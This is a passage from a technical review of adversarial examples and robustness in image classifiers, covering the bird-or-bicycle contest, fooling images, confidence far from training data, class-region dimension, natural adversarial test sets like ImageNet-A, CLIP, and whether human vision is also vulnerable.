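The two networks with standard training got fewer than one in ten images right under either pixel attack. Having to choose only between two very different things, with some freedom to abstain, hardly protected them, so the MetaFilter user's guess was wrong for standard training. A simpler warm-up task with two classes of handwritten digits was no easier: even a baseline with adversarial training got only 19.6% right under SPSA and none under the other two attacks.

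The two successful entries changed the training. One was TRADES, the variant of adversarial training that Ma and colleagues also used. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced it, shows images of bicycles that the network still classified as bicycles after an attack had given them obvious features of birds. The December entry, by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, combined adversarial training with a penalty that keeps the loss nearly linear around each image. This fits Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding that robust networks are more linear near images than ordinary networks are.

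A perfect score in the warm-up is weak evidence by itself, because a defender can design a network against attacks that never change. Brown and colleagues showed this with a two-line defence that stopped both pixel attacks. It added a little random noise to each image, which kept shifting the border that the boundary attack follows. It also rounded the output to 0 or 1, which left SPSA with no gradient to estimate. An attacker who knew about the defence could work around it. The main contest was meant to catch such defences by letting attackers respond to each one.

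There is no public sign that the main contest took place. In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were checking the December entry and preparing to launch. According to Ecosyste.ms, the project's code was last changed in September 2020, and users later asked whether the organisers had abandoned the contest. The project's pages mention no prize and no defence that survived 90 days. The contest showed that limiting the task to two classes is not enough to prevent confident errors and that adversarial training beats a fixed set of attacks, but it left open whether any classifier could avoid confident errors on every clear picture of a bird or a bicycle.

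### What abstaining requires

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved a limit on how much easier abstaining can be than answering when perturbations are small. The limit holds even though a classifier can abstain by noticing that something is wrong with an image, without working out what it shows. Suppose a system classifies ordinary photographs correctly and, for any change of size up to ε, either abstains or still gives the right answer. Anyone with such a system can build a classifier that never abstains and withstands changes up to ε/2.

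Given an image that an attacker may have altered by up to ε/2, the new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one on which the old system doesn't abstain, then gives the old system's answer for that image. The search always succeeds, because the original photograph is within ε/2 and the old system answers on it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original photograph, so the old system's answer there is correct.

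No computer could finish this search for real photographs, so the result doesn't rule out a practical system that abstains reliably on tasks where no practical classifier is robust. But the new classifier needs no more training data than the old system. If robust classification takes a great deal of data, as Schmidt and colleagues proved for some tasks, then reliable abstention does too.

Tramèr also used the theorem to check the published results of 14 methods for detecting attacked images. For 12 of them, the results would imply a classifier far more robust than any known one, so those detectors probably work less well than reported.

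### Pictures of nothing

The contest excluded images that show nothing recognisable. Such an image has no right class, so any confident answer is an error and the classifier ought to abstain. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed how bad standard networks are at abstaining on these images.

The images came from an evolutionary algorithm, which started with random images, changed them at random, and kept the image that got the highest probability so far for each class. In one version, the algorithm changed pixels independently, which produced images that looked like static. In the other, it changed a small program that computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns such as stripes and repeated shapes.

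A network for MNIST digits gave both the static and the patterns a median probability of 99.99% for the target digit within 200 rounds, though none of them looked like digits. An ImageNet network was harder to fool. After 20,000 rounds, the static reached a median of only 21.6%, although it passed 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The patterns reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 rounds. Many contained a recognisable clue to their class, such as the red stitching on a white background in the "baseball". People could often see the connection once they knew the class, but would not have guessed the class from the image.

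Nguyen and colleagues attributed this to classifiers learning where to draw the borders between classes. Standard training doesn't require the region assigned to a class to stay close to that class's photographs, so the region can be much larger than the area they occupy. An image deep inside the region gets a high probability even if it resembles none of the photographs.

To teach the network to reject fooling images, the researchers added a class for them, retrained the network, and evolved new images against it. For MNIST, this failed 15 times in a row. By the last round, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, but evolution still found new ones that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. For ImageNet, a single round with 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%.

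The improvement on ImageNet was less general than it looks. When the researchers tested the retrained network on 70 recognisable pictures that people had made with the same kind of program, it put 45 of them in the class for fooling images. It had learned to recognise pictures made this way, apparently regardless of whether they showed anything. The researchers suspected that such pictures are easier to tell from photographs than from digits.

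They also suggested a different kind of model that estimates how likely an image is to occur and so could report low confidence when the image is unlikely. These models did not yet work well on large photographs. Later ones did not clearly solve the problem either, because some rated images from unrelated collections as quite likely.

### Why confidence grows with distance

High confidence far from the training images is a mathematical consequence of how most standard networks are designed. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks that use the ReLU or similar functions. If all the numbers in almost any image are multiplied by the same factor, the probability the network assigns to one class approaches 1 as that factor grows.

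The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many convex pieces of its input space. As α increases, the scaled image moves outwards along a straight line, and a straight line can't re-enter a convex piece after leaving it. Because there are finitely many pieces, the image must stay in a single piece beyond some distance.

In that last piece, the score of class k is

fₖ(αx) = α × (vₖ·x) + aₖ

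where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The class with the largest value of vₖ·x gains on all the others at a constant rate as α grows, and the softmax turns a growing lead in score into a probability that approaches 1. Suppose there are two classes and the leader gains one point each time α increases by 1. When its lead reaches 10 points, its probability is 99.995%. The theorem fails only if two classes have exactly the same v in that piece, or if x happens to lie in a direction where two classes tie.

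A rule such as "abstain if no class gets 90%" therefore can't catch these inputs. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to make a network less confident, only delays the rise in confidence. Changing only the weights wouldn't help either, except in the rare cases where classes tie. This result is unusually strong support for the view that confident errors come from properties of neural networks, because it holds however the network was trained.

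The problem depends on the network's design, though. Hein and colleagues also proved that a network whose units respond only near stored training examples gives every class nearly the same probability far from them. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a ReLU network can avoid the problem if it has an extra class of a suitable form, which outweighs the original classes once the input is far enough from the training data.

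The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because brightness can't increase without limit. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.5 reaches the limit when it doubles. The outer region where the proof guarantees high confidence may lie entirely outside the cube of possible images. The theorem also doesn't cover small changes near a photograph, or the turtle.

To test networks inside the cube, Hein and colleagues multiplied random static by growing factors until a network gave some class a probability of 99.9%. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the median factor was 8.1. They then reduced every pixel value above 1 to 1. At a factor of 8.1, this changes about seven in eight values and leaves a mostly white picture with scattered dots. The network still gave some class a probability above 95% for 99.9% of these pictures. Standard networks are therefore also confident about meaningless images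 inside the cube, although the theorem doesn't make this unavoidable there.

Training can change that. In a method called ACET, half of each batch consists of smoothed noise, and the network pays a penalty for giving any class a high probability there. As in adversarial training, the computer first alters each noise image, within an L∞ budget of 0.3, to make the network as confident as possible. The researchers compared ACET with standard training and with a simpler method that used the noise images unaltered. For CIFAR-10, where a network in complete doubt would give each class 10%, the average probability of the top class was:

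| Images | Standard training | Training on noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Attacked CIFAR-10 photographs | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

The network learned to be uncertain about noise without losing accuracy when it was trained to do so. It remained uncertain even when the noise had been altered by an attack. This is expected if training demands explain the confident errors, since standard training never requires uncertainty. But the uncertainty did not extend to CIFAR-100, whose photographs show other kinds of object, and it extended only partly to attacked photographs. The network's average confidence on attacked photographs fell, but its confidence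 still barely helped distinguish them from unaltered ones.

### How much of image space a class covers

Nguyen and colleagues guessed that a network's classes cover far more of the space of images than photographs do. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tried to measure this excess in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* and argued that it causes adversarial examples.

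They define a class region as the set of all possible images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To collect samples from it, they start with random static, follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class, and stop once it passes 0.9. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their main directions, the effective dimension is

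(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Samples that vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in any others have an effective dimension of 20.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the class regions had an effective dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while the photographs of a class had about 10. A second method, which compares the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the regions and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the first method gave more than 130,000 out of 150,528 for the regions and about 20 for the photographs.

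The researchers found much the same in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions instead of choosing from a list of classes. They collected images that closely matched a given caption. The dimension of this set was above 135,000 for "a photo of a bedroom" and no different for a caption of random letters.

Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that each class region fills much of the cube and that every photograph must be close to the regions of all the wrong classes. Robustness would then require much smaller regions. Training could change their size, unlike the cause identified in the theorems based on concentration of measure.

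It predicts that more robust networks should have class regions of lower dimension, and the researchers found this across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, none of which had been trained to have smaller regions. A network with a robust accuracy of 43% had regions of about 1,400 to 3,000 dimensions, depending on the class, and samples from them still looked like noise. In the most robust networks, the regions averaged about 250 dimensions. One of these networks had regions of only 80 to 140 dimensions for deer, dogs and horses, and some samples from those regions were recognisable animals.

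This correlation is striking, but adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy without one causing the other. A better test would shrink the regions directly and check whether robustness improved. The ACET results give some reason to doubt that it would. That training lowered a network's confidence on a wide range of noise, which should have removed much of the noise from its class regions, yet the network remained fairly confident on attacked photographs. Hein and colleagues didn't measure the regions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

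The fixed threshold of 0.9 also makes the networks harder to compare. Standard networks often give correctly classified test photographs a probability of 0.95 or more, while robust ones give them only 0.6 to 0.7. A robust network's class region, as defined here, therefore excludes many ordinary photographs that the network classifies correctly. This generally lower confidence may explain some of the fall in dimension.

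The sampling method also affects the measured dimension. Random static varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a slight change is enough to make a network classify static as a cat, the samples are still almost pure static when the search stops, and their dimension is close to 3,072. The measurement therefore partly reflects how close static lies to every class region. Salvatore and colleagues reported, as a second successful prediction, that the distance from static to a region grows as the region's dimension falls, but their sampling method made some such relation likely. They repeated the distance measurement for one class, starting from photographs instead of static, and got similar but slightly shorter distances. With the more robust networks, the search sometimes needed added noise or momentum, and it failed for two combinations of network and class.

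Dimension is also different from size, since a tiny ball can extend in all 3,072 directions and still be far from nearly everything. A network's output changes continuously, so any image even slightly inside a class region has neighbours in every direction that are inside it too. Every such region therefore has 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense. So does the set of images that people would call a cat, since a cat with faint noise in any pixel is still a cat. The figure of 10 to 20 describes a collection of photographs rather than all the images that people would accept.

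In their simplified model, the researchers treated a class region as an ellipsoid and calculated its squared distance from a random image in 3,072 dimensions. The squared distance fell from about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions to about 50, or a distance of about 7, for one that extends in every direction. The usual L∞ budget of 8/255 allows a change with a length of at most 1.7, so in this model even a region of full dimension would be out of reach for most attacks.

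Standard training never penalises a network for a confident answer on the static that fills most of the cube, so large class regions are unsurprising. Reznik and colleagues make a similar point about fooling images in general. These images reveal a real difference between networks and people, but they test only indirectly where a network puts the border between two kinds of object, because classifiers learn to tell objects from one another and not from things that aren't objects.

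### Images that divide robust networks

For their own experiment, Reznik and colleagues therefore made images that people could classify. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, with robust accuracy from 42% to 62%, and searched for images on which two of the networks gave different answers. Earlier searches of this kind had adjusted pixels directly, which often produced unrecognisable images when the networks were robust. Reznik and colleagues instead used an evolutionary algorithm to adjust the settings of BigGAN, a program that generates images in the style of ImageNet, so that most of the results contained something like an object.

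The targets came from eight classes, including lions, golden retrievers, garbage trucks and container ships. For each pair of networks and each pair of classes, the researchers kept the three images that divided the networks most sharply, 1,008 in all. Sixty people took part, and ten of them judged each image. They had to choose between the two classes the networks had given and say how sure they were.

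On images made so that it and another network would choose differently, each network agreed with people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other nine people matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' figures mostly follow from the design, so they don't prove that robust networks do no better than chance. Because the two networks chose differently on every image, each person's choice agreed with exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks had to be 50%, however good or bad they were.

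The result does show that no network stood out. If one of the four had classified images much as people do, people would have sided with it nearly every time, and the other three would have scored well below 50%. In simulations where people's choices followed one network's probabilities, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. In the actual experiment, people split almost evenly between the two networks in every pair, at most 58 to 42. The splits were also nearly even for images on which all ten people agreed and for choices people felt certain about. So for many of these images, people had no doubt about the answer and one robust network was clearly wrong, but neither network in a pair was wrong much more often than the other.

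Seventeen other robust networks from RobustBench, which were not used to make the images, provide a fairer comparison. On average, they matched a person's choice 67.3% of the time. Two people agreed on 81.3% of the same images, while two of the networks matched each other on only 67.2%. All 17 matched people's choices more often than chance, so robust networks share something with human vision, but each matched people less often than people agreed with one another. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not match people more often.

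That comparison still favours people somewhat. The images were chosen because robust networks disagree on them, and the 17 networks had similar training, so many of the same images were probably hard for them too. Nobody could search in the same way for images on which two particular people disagree. The 14-point gap therefore applies to a selected set of difficult images and would presumably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

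Of the evidence here, this study comes closest to the bird-or-bicycle contest, which apparently never took place. The attacker could choose any image, people supplied the right answers, and the only options were two classes, often as different as a lion and a garbage truck. The networks still made plain mistakes on such images despite adversarial training. Unlike in the contest, however, they had learned 1,000 classes instead of two, and none of them could abstain.

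## Errors on unusual photographs with no attacker

Classifiers also make mistakes on unaltered photographs, and these mistakes show which classes a network confuses. Tests on unusual photographs also show whether broader training that includes no attacks removes the weakness that attackers exploit.

### What networks confuse by themselves

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every apparent mistake that a network with 3 billion weights made on about 20,000 ImageNet photographs. The test accepted the name of any object in the picture, and the network still appeared to make 676 mistakes. Five reviewers found that in 298 of these cases the answer was right or debatable, or the official label was at fault, which left 378 real mistakes.

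Most of these were near misses. In 64.0% of them, the network confused two similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. In another 14.3%, the picture showed something that has no ImageNet class, and the network labeled it as a close relative, for example "hamster" for a chinchilla. The pairs it confused most often were two kinds of lizard and two kinds of lemur, five times each.

Only 13.8% of the mistakes involved an answer that resembled nothing relevant in the picture. These were about 52 photographs, fewer than three in every thousand tested. The setting often seemed to explain these mistakes. For example, the network classified a hammer standing upright outdoors as a shovel, and the ten most similar training photographs all showed shovels standing upright outdoors. Geirhos and colleagues described shortcuts of this kind.

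The reviewers judged 40.7% of the real mistakes to be obvious to anyone who knew the classes, including a picture of dough that the network classified as a jigsaw puzzle. A more accurate network made 249 real mistakes, in much the same proportions. This agrees with Bertinetto and colleagues' finding that the severity of errors has hardly changed as their number has fallen. On 1,000 of the photographs, both networks scored higher than the best person tested, although that person was slightly better than the networks at recognising objects, as opposed to animals and plants.

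Faulty labels also distort the scores of newer models. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports that recent image-text models scored 83% to 85% on the original ImageNet validation set and 91% to 93% on a cleaner one. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), GPT-4o's free-form answers matched the original label for 70.9% of 31,250 photographs and a corrected label for 77.6%.

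Absurd confusions are rare on ordinary photographs, even though the standard loss does nothing specific to prevent them. But networks are trained on ordinary photographs, so researchers have also collected harder ones.

### Photographs that most networks got wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 unaltered photographs. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that nobody should mix up, so that a typical error would be calling a Persian cat a candle. They downloaded pictures labelled by users of websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, and ran them through two ResNet-50 networks. They discarded a picture if either network classified any of ten crops correctly or gave the right class a probability above 15%, then picked clear examples from the rest by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed the networks' filter,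 and 80 went into the test set.

The pictures were selected to fool ResNet-50, so it was bound to do badly, but networks of other designs did badly too. A DenseNet-121 classified about 2% of them correctly, while ordinary networks usually get at least 90% right on standard photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that the graduate students who assembled the set would get about 90% of it right.

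Some of the errors were as strange as mistaking a turtle for a rifle. The classifier's label jumped between unrelated classes in successive frames of a swimming alligator, and for other pictures of the alligator it was "cliff", "lynx" or "fox squirrel". Other errors depended on the background, such as "shovel" for pictures with snow and "nail" for pictures with wood.

The researchers then tried a range of remedies:

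| Network and training | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50, photographs restyled with textures from paintings | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50, parts of other photographs pasted in (CutMix) | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on about 14 million photographs | 11.4% |
| ResNet-152, a deeper version | 6.1% |
| ResNet-152 with redesigned layers (Res2Net) | 22.4% |
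| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |

Changing the network's design improved accuracy more than training on ten times as much data did, though the transformer was also trained on heavily altered photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on four-fifths of ImageNet-A. It still got less than 2% of the remaining fifth right, so a few thousand hard examples were not enough to teach the network to classify such photographs.

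ObjectNet, another test set from 2019, controls for the setting instead of selecting pictures that fool a network. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), ObjectNet's makers had members of the public photograph objects while controlling the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint. A network that relies on a stove to recognize a pan can't use that cue when the pan is on a bed. ObjectNet has 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's.

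### What raised the scores

Networks now do well on both sets. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, reported 92.6% accuracy on ImageNet-A and 88.2% on ObjectNet's ImageNet classes, higher than any other model in their comparison. Like CLIP, their network, from Meta, was trained to match images with captions. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with a short text for each class and picking the closest match, without having trained on ImageNet's labels. Its score on ImageNet-A is slightly above the students' estimated 90%, but ImageNet-A's photographs came from public websites, so training sets collected from the web may contain some of them.

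The amount and variety of data seem to account for most of the rise. *DINOv2* (2023) compares large transformers by training a simple linear classifier on the output of each. A transformer trained only on ImageNet's photographs scored 10.2% on ImageNet-A, and one trained on 2 billion captioned web images scored 63.8%. Their training methods also differed, so data may not explain the whole difference. Still, using a large transformer clearly wasn't enough for a high score. Hendrycks and colleagues had found design more important than data, but the largest training set they tried held about 14 million photographs.

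Captions could be the reason instead, since a caption describes more of a picture than a label does. But *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP models trained on a captioned version of ImageNet cope no better with changed conditions than networks trained on its labels. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) likewise traces the advantage to the training images. The best evidence is a network that never used captions. Under the linear-classifier test, *DINOv3* (2025) gives these results:

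| Network | What it learned from | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | captioned images | 89.0% | 80.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | captioned images | 84.6% | 78.6% |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 86.9% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 81.7% | 66.4% |

A network with 22 billion weights, trained on billions of labelled images, scored 83.8% and 74.3% in a slightly different test. Networks trained with labels, with captions and on images alone have therefore all scored highly when given enough pictures.

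Model size and training details also matter. The three versions of Perception Encoder, with about 0.1, 0.3 and 1.9 billion weights for processing images, scored 62.4%, 89.0% and 92.6% on ImageNet-A, though the larger versions received higher-resolution images. Their scores on ordinary ImageNet photographs differed by only seven points. Bolya and colleagues improved the training procedure while holding the data and computing power fixed. Finishing the training on larger images added 0.5 points on ImageNet but an average of 1.4 points across six test sets, most of them harder. Randomly cropping, flipping and changing the brightness of training images added 2.4 points on ObjectNet.

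### Familiar objects in strange poses

An object can also look unusual because of the camera angle. Alcorn and colleagues reported in 2019 that strange poses of familiar objects easily fool neural networks. The unaltered objects in the turtle experiment had shown the same effect.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and neural networks the same test in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 3D models of 51 familiar objects with no background, each upright and at 180 random angles. They used a network called EfficientNet, which took no further part, to select the rotated views. For each object, they picked one view that EfficientNet classified correctly and, if there was one, a view that it misclassified. It had classified a rotated bow tie as a hammerhead shark, a canoe as a toaster and a corkscrew as a unicycle. These answers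 are as far from the truth as "rifle" is from "turtle", even though no attacker had designed the images to cause errors.

For every image, people and models chose between the right name and one wrong name, so guessing would give 50%:

| Who classified the objects | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
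| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

The selection of poses somewhat biased the comparison against the classifiers, because networks tend to make the same mistakes. The five classifiers averaged 80.0% on the views that EfficientNet got right and 54.2% on those it got wrong, while people were almost perfect on both.

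People who saw the images for 40 milliseconds did about as badly as the classifiers, but they made different mistakes. The classifiers labeled a rotated stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people recognized it from its overall structure. The classifiers did better than people on a jellyfish whose outline suggests a lampshade.

One of these 2024 neural networks, Gemini, already matched people, so this kind of failure can't be a fixed limit of neural networks. Ollikka and colleagues couldn't determine why Gemini did so well. It may have learned from more images or more rotated objects, or it may have been able to reconsider the picture in light of the two names. Its training data may also have included these same 3D models, which were available online.

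### Texture and shape

The stretcher and the matches illustrate a wider tendency. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues replaced the textures in ImageNet photographs and concluded that classifiers rely on texture and make too little use of shape. If so, a swimming alligator surrounded by an unfamiliar surface would be hard for a classifier to recognize but easy for a person.

The preference for texture comes at least partly from training, since changing the training images can shift it. The 2019 remedy was to train on photographs restyled with textures from paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. Hendrycks and colleagues report that this makes networks much better at handling artificial corruptions but added only 0.13 points on ImageNet-A, which contains the hardest photographs. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that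 a programme of training images modelled on human development also makes networks rely on shape.

### Errors among familiar images

All these tests use inputs that differ from the training photographs, so unfamiliarity could explain every error. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, removed that explanation by generating the training and test images in the same way. They rendered about half a million training images of 3D objects in 11 categories. For both training and test images, they drew the camera's position, direction and field of view, and the number, position and colour of the lights, at random from the same fixed ranges. Every object had the same plain surface and every image the same background, which ruled out shortcuts based on texture or setting.

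They then started from a correctly classified image and searched for a nearby camera position or lighting that caused an error. The search used trial and error rather than gradients and stayed within the ranges used in training. For a standard ResNet18, it found errors near 71% of the images by moving the camera an average of 1.83% of its range, and near 42% by changing the lighting. When the camera moved, a vision transformer failed near 85% of images, and two networks designed to ignore small shifts of the picture failed near 45% and 53%.

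The training procedure could have sampled any of the misleading images. They contained no added noise, and the network had learned from many images with similar camera angles and lighting. Madan and colleagues found the errors spread throughout the ranges of angles and lighting with no clear pattern, and they didn't cluster at odd angles or in poor light.

However, ResNet18 classified only 75% of random test images correctly, and the transformer only 58%. When a network misclassifies a quarter of all images and the errors are scattered everywhere, a search is likely to find one nearby. The experiment therefore shows that familiar inputs can fool a mediocre classifier, but it does not show whether they would also fool one that was almost always right.

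The same paper also tested networks on a simpler task, sorting lists of numbers into two classes whose ranges didn't overlap. Networks with more than 99% accuracy still had errors near almost every point until the training set became very large. Lengthening the lists from 20 to 100 numbers raised the number of examples needed almost a hundredfold, and with 500 numbers even 10 million examples were too few. Adding 20,000 of the errors to a training set of 100,000 made no difference.

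Madan and colleagues attribute the errors to geometry, arguing that in many dimensions most points lie close to the true border between classes. This may hold for the lists of numbers, but it is less plausible for the rendered objects, because an aeroplane doesn't nearly become a car when the camera moves by 2%. Another of their results suggests that training misses robust networks. They took a robust network for the 20-dimensional task and retrained it, changing one thing at a time. The search succeeded for only 8% of points when they drew new data, but for 99% when they kept the same data and used new random starting weights.

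These results rule out the simple version of the training-demands view, in which networks fail only on inputs unlike their training images. They do not rule out a more careful version, in which networks are trained to have a low average loss and can achieve it while still making scattered errors on familiar kinds of images, which a search then finds.

Larger networks have similar trouble with small, realistic changes. Madan and colleagues used a program that generates new views of a photograph to find slight changes of perspective that fooled both CLIP and ResNet18. They couldn't be sure, however, that the new views resembled the training images. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that modern networks, including DINOv2, still have trouble when a picture shifts by a few pixels, and more so on ImageNet-A. It also presents a method for choosing which part of the picture to classify, which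 provably makes any classifier robust to such shifts.

### Unusual photographs and small perturbations compared

If fragile features or poor understanding of objects caused both kinds of failure, a network that improved on unusual photographs should also become harder to attack. CLIP can be used to test this because it made large gains on unaltered photographs. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, compared accuracy on ImageNet with accuracy on seven other sets of natural photographs. The gap between the two was up to 75% smaller for CLIP than for ordinary networks.

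*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) tested CLIP models and standard ImageNet networks on natural photographs, artificially altered photographs and adversarial examples. CLIP did better on the natural photographs but generally no better on the altered photographs or adversarial examples. Its lack of an advantage on adversarial examples is consistent with the very high dimension that Salvatore and colleagues measured for its class regions.

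Broad training helps against some disturbances. Zimmerli and colleagues found that attacks they had not calculated from the network, such as their coloured patterns, succeeded less often against networks that were larger or trained on more images. But most CLIP models did worse than expected for the amount of data they were trained on, and DINOv2, which was trained without captions, did best. Networks trained on more data also tended to be larger, so the effects of size and data are hard to separate.

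Training a classifier to resist attacks can also lower its accuracy on unusual photographs. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's already tiny score on ImageNet-A. *Double Visual Defense* examined two methods that take a finished CLIP model and briefly train it against attacks on ImageNet photographs. Accuracy on unaltered ImageNet-A pictures fell by about 50 points with one method and 45 with the other, and accuracy on ObjectNet fell by about 30. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found the same trade-off on other image collections, where only two passes through ImageNet made CLIP much more robust to attacks but less accurate on unaltered pictures.

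Robustness does not have to come with that large a loss. *Double Visual Defense* attributes the loss to the narrow data used for the extra training, which made the networks fit ImageNet too closely. A CLIP model that faced attacks throughout its training, on varied web images, kept much more of its general ability while also resisting attacks.

The training-demands view explains this pattern most easily. Networks trained on varied photographs had to recognise objects in odd settings, and they learned to. They didn't learn to resist calculated changes, which their training never required. When networks were trained on varied data to do both, they made progress on both. The view would be harder to defend if CLIP had gained nothing from its data, or if adversarial training on the same data had failed.

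The result only partly supports the network-property view. Small perturbations remained effective despite a large change in training data and a different way of learning, as one would expect if the fragility came from how networks compute. But errors on strange poses and unusual settings turned out not to reflect such a limit. A defender of this view would now have to confine it to small perturbations and explain why adversarial training makes even those less effective.

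Geometry explains particularly well why CLIP might be no more resistant to attack. Ford and colleagues' formula links errors in noise to nearby errors. Tests on artificially altered images usually include noisy ones, so if CLIP does no better on these tests, the formula gives no reason to expect better resistance. On the view that ordinary training misses robust networks, billions of extra photographs need not help either, because gradient descent can still arrive at a fragile solution that fits them all.

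CLIP's scores on unusual photographs rose without any general gain in resistance to small perturbations, but this divergence is well supported only for CLIP and its close relatives up to 2024. It doesn't show how the multimodal models of 2025 and 2026 respond to small perturbations, nor do high scores on unusual photographs.

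## Whether human and monkey vision is robust

People who look at the printed turtle see a turtle. Many researchers take this as proof that robust recognition is possible. Human vision is accurate and faint computed patterns don't seem to disturb it, so they conclude that nothing, including geometry, makes such errors unavoidable. Daniely and Schacham relied on this reasoning. If people also have adversarial examples, the proof fails, and it becomes more plausible that every classifier of high-dimensional images is fragile.

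### Attacking a system without its gradient

Attacks on networks follow a gradient, but nobody can calculate a gradient for a person, or show a single person millions of slightly different images. Researchers have therefore computed image alterations for artificial networks, or for a model fitted to brain recordings, and then tested whether the altered images also affect people or monkeys.

An attack developed on a substitute can miss weaknesses in the real target. Nakkiran's attack fooled one network almost every time but hardly ever worked on a freshly trained one, so someone who could attack the second network only through the first would have thought it robust. Reznik and colleagues cite Kriegeskorte's 2015 suggestion that each person's vision may have similar weaknesses, which stay hidden because experimenters can't target an individual observer. A substitute attack that works on people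 reveals a real weakness, but if it fails, people may still be vulnerable to a better attack.

### Alterations computed for networks

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues made the substitute attack as likely to fool people as they could. They computed each alteration to fool ten networks at once, because such alterations transfer better to systems the attacker can't inspect. They added a layer to the front of each network that blurred the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. They showed people each picture for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing black-and-white patterns, so that people would make some mistakes even on unaltered pictures and a small effect would be measurable.

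In this experiment, 38 people sorted pictures into cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. The alterations were visible, changing each pixel value by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. As a control, the researchers turned each alteration upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but meant it had almost no effect on networks. Most people did worse with the real alteration than with the control: 22 of 35 for pets, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for vegetables.

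In another condition, both available answers were wrong. For example, people might have to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog after an alteration had pushed the image towards "dog". They chose the target class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, so the alterations did more than make the images harder to recognise.

With unlimited time, people generally recognised the original object. Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations. Longer viewing may make people more robust by bringing in the brain's feedback connections, which ordinary classifiers lack. Or people with more time may be just as vulnerable, but to alterations that an attacker can't find using networks without feedback.

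Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller alterations, from 2 to 16 brightness steps. People compared two altered copies of the same picture instead of naming an object. In one experiment, the researchers altered each copy towards a different wrong class. They might show two pictures of an omelette and ask which looked more like a cat. In other trials they asked about the other class, so a person who picked the less damaged copy each time would have shown no bias.

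About 56% of the time, the 389 people in this experiment chose the copy that the networks would have chosen. That is an average over the four sizes of alteration, and the figure for the smallest was 52%. A network that wasn't used to compute the alterations matched the other networks' choice 85.3% of the time.

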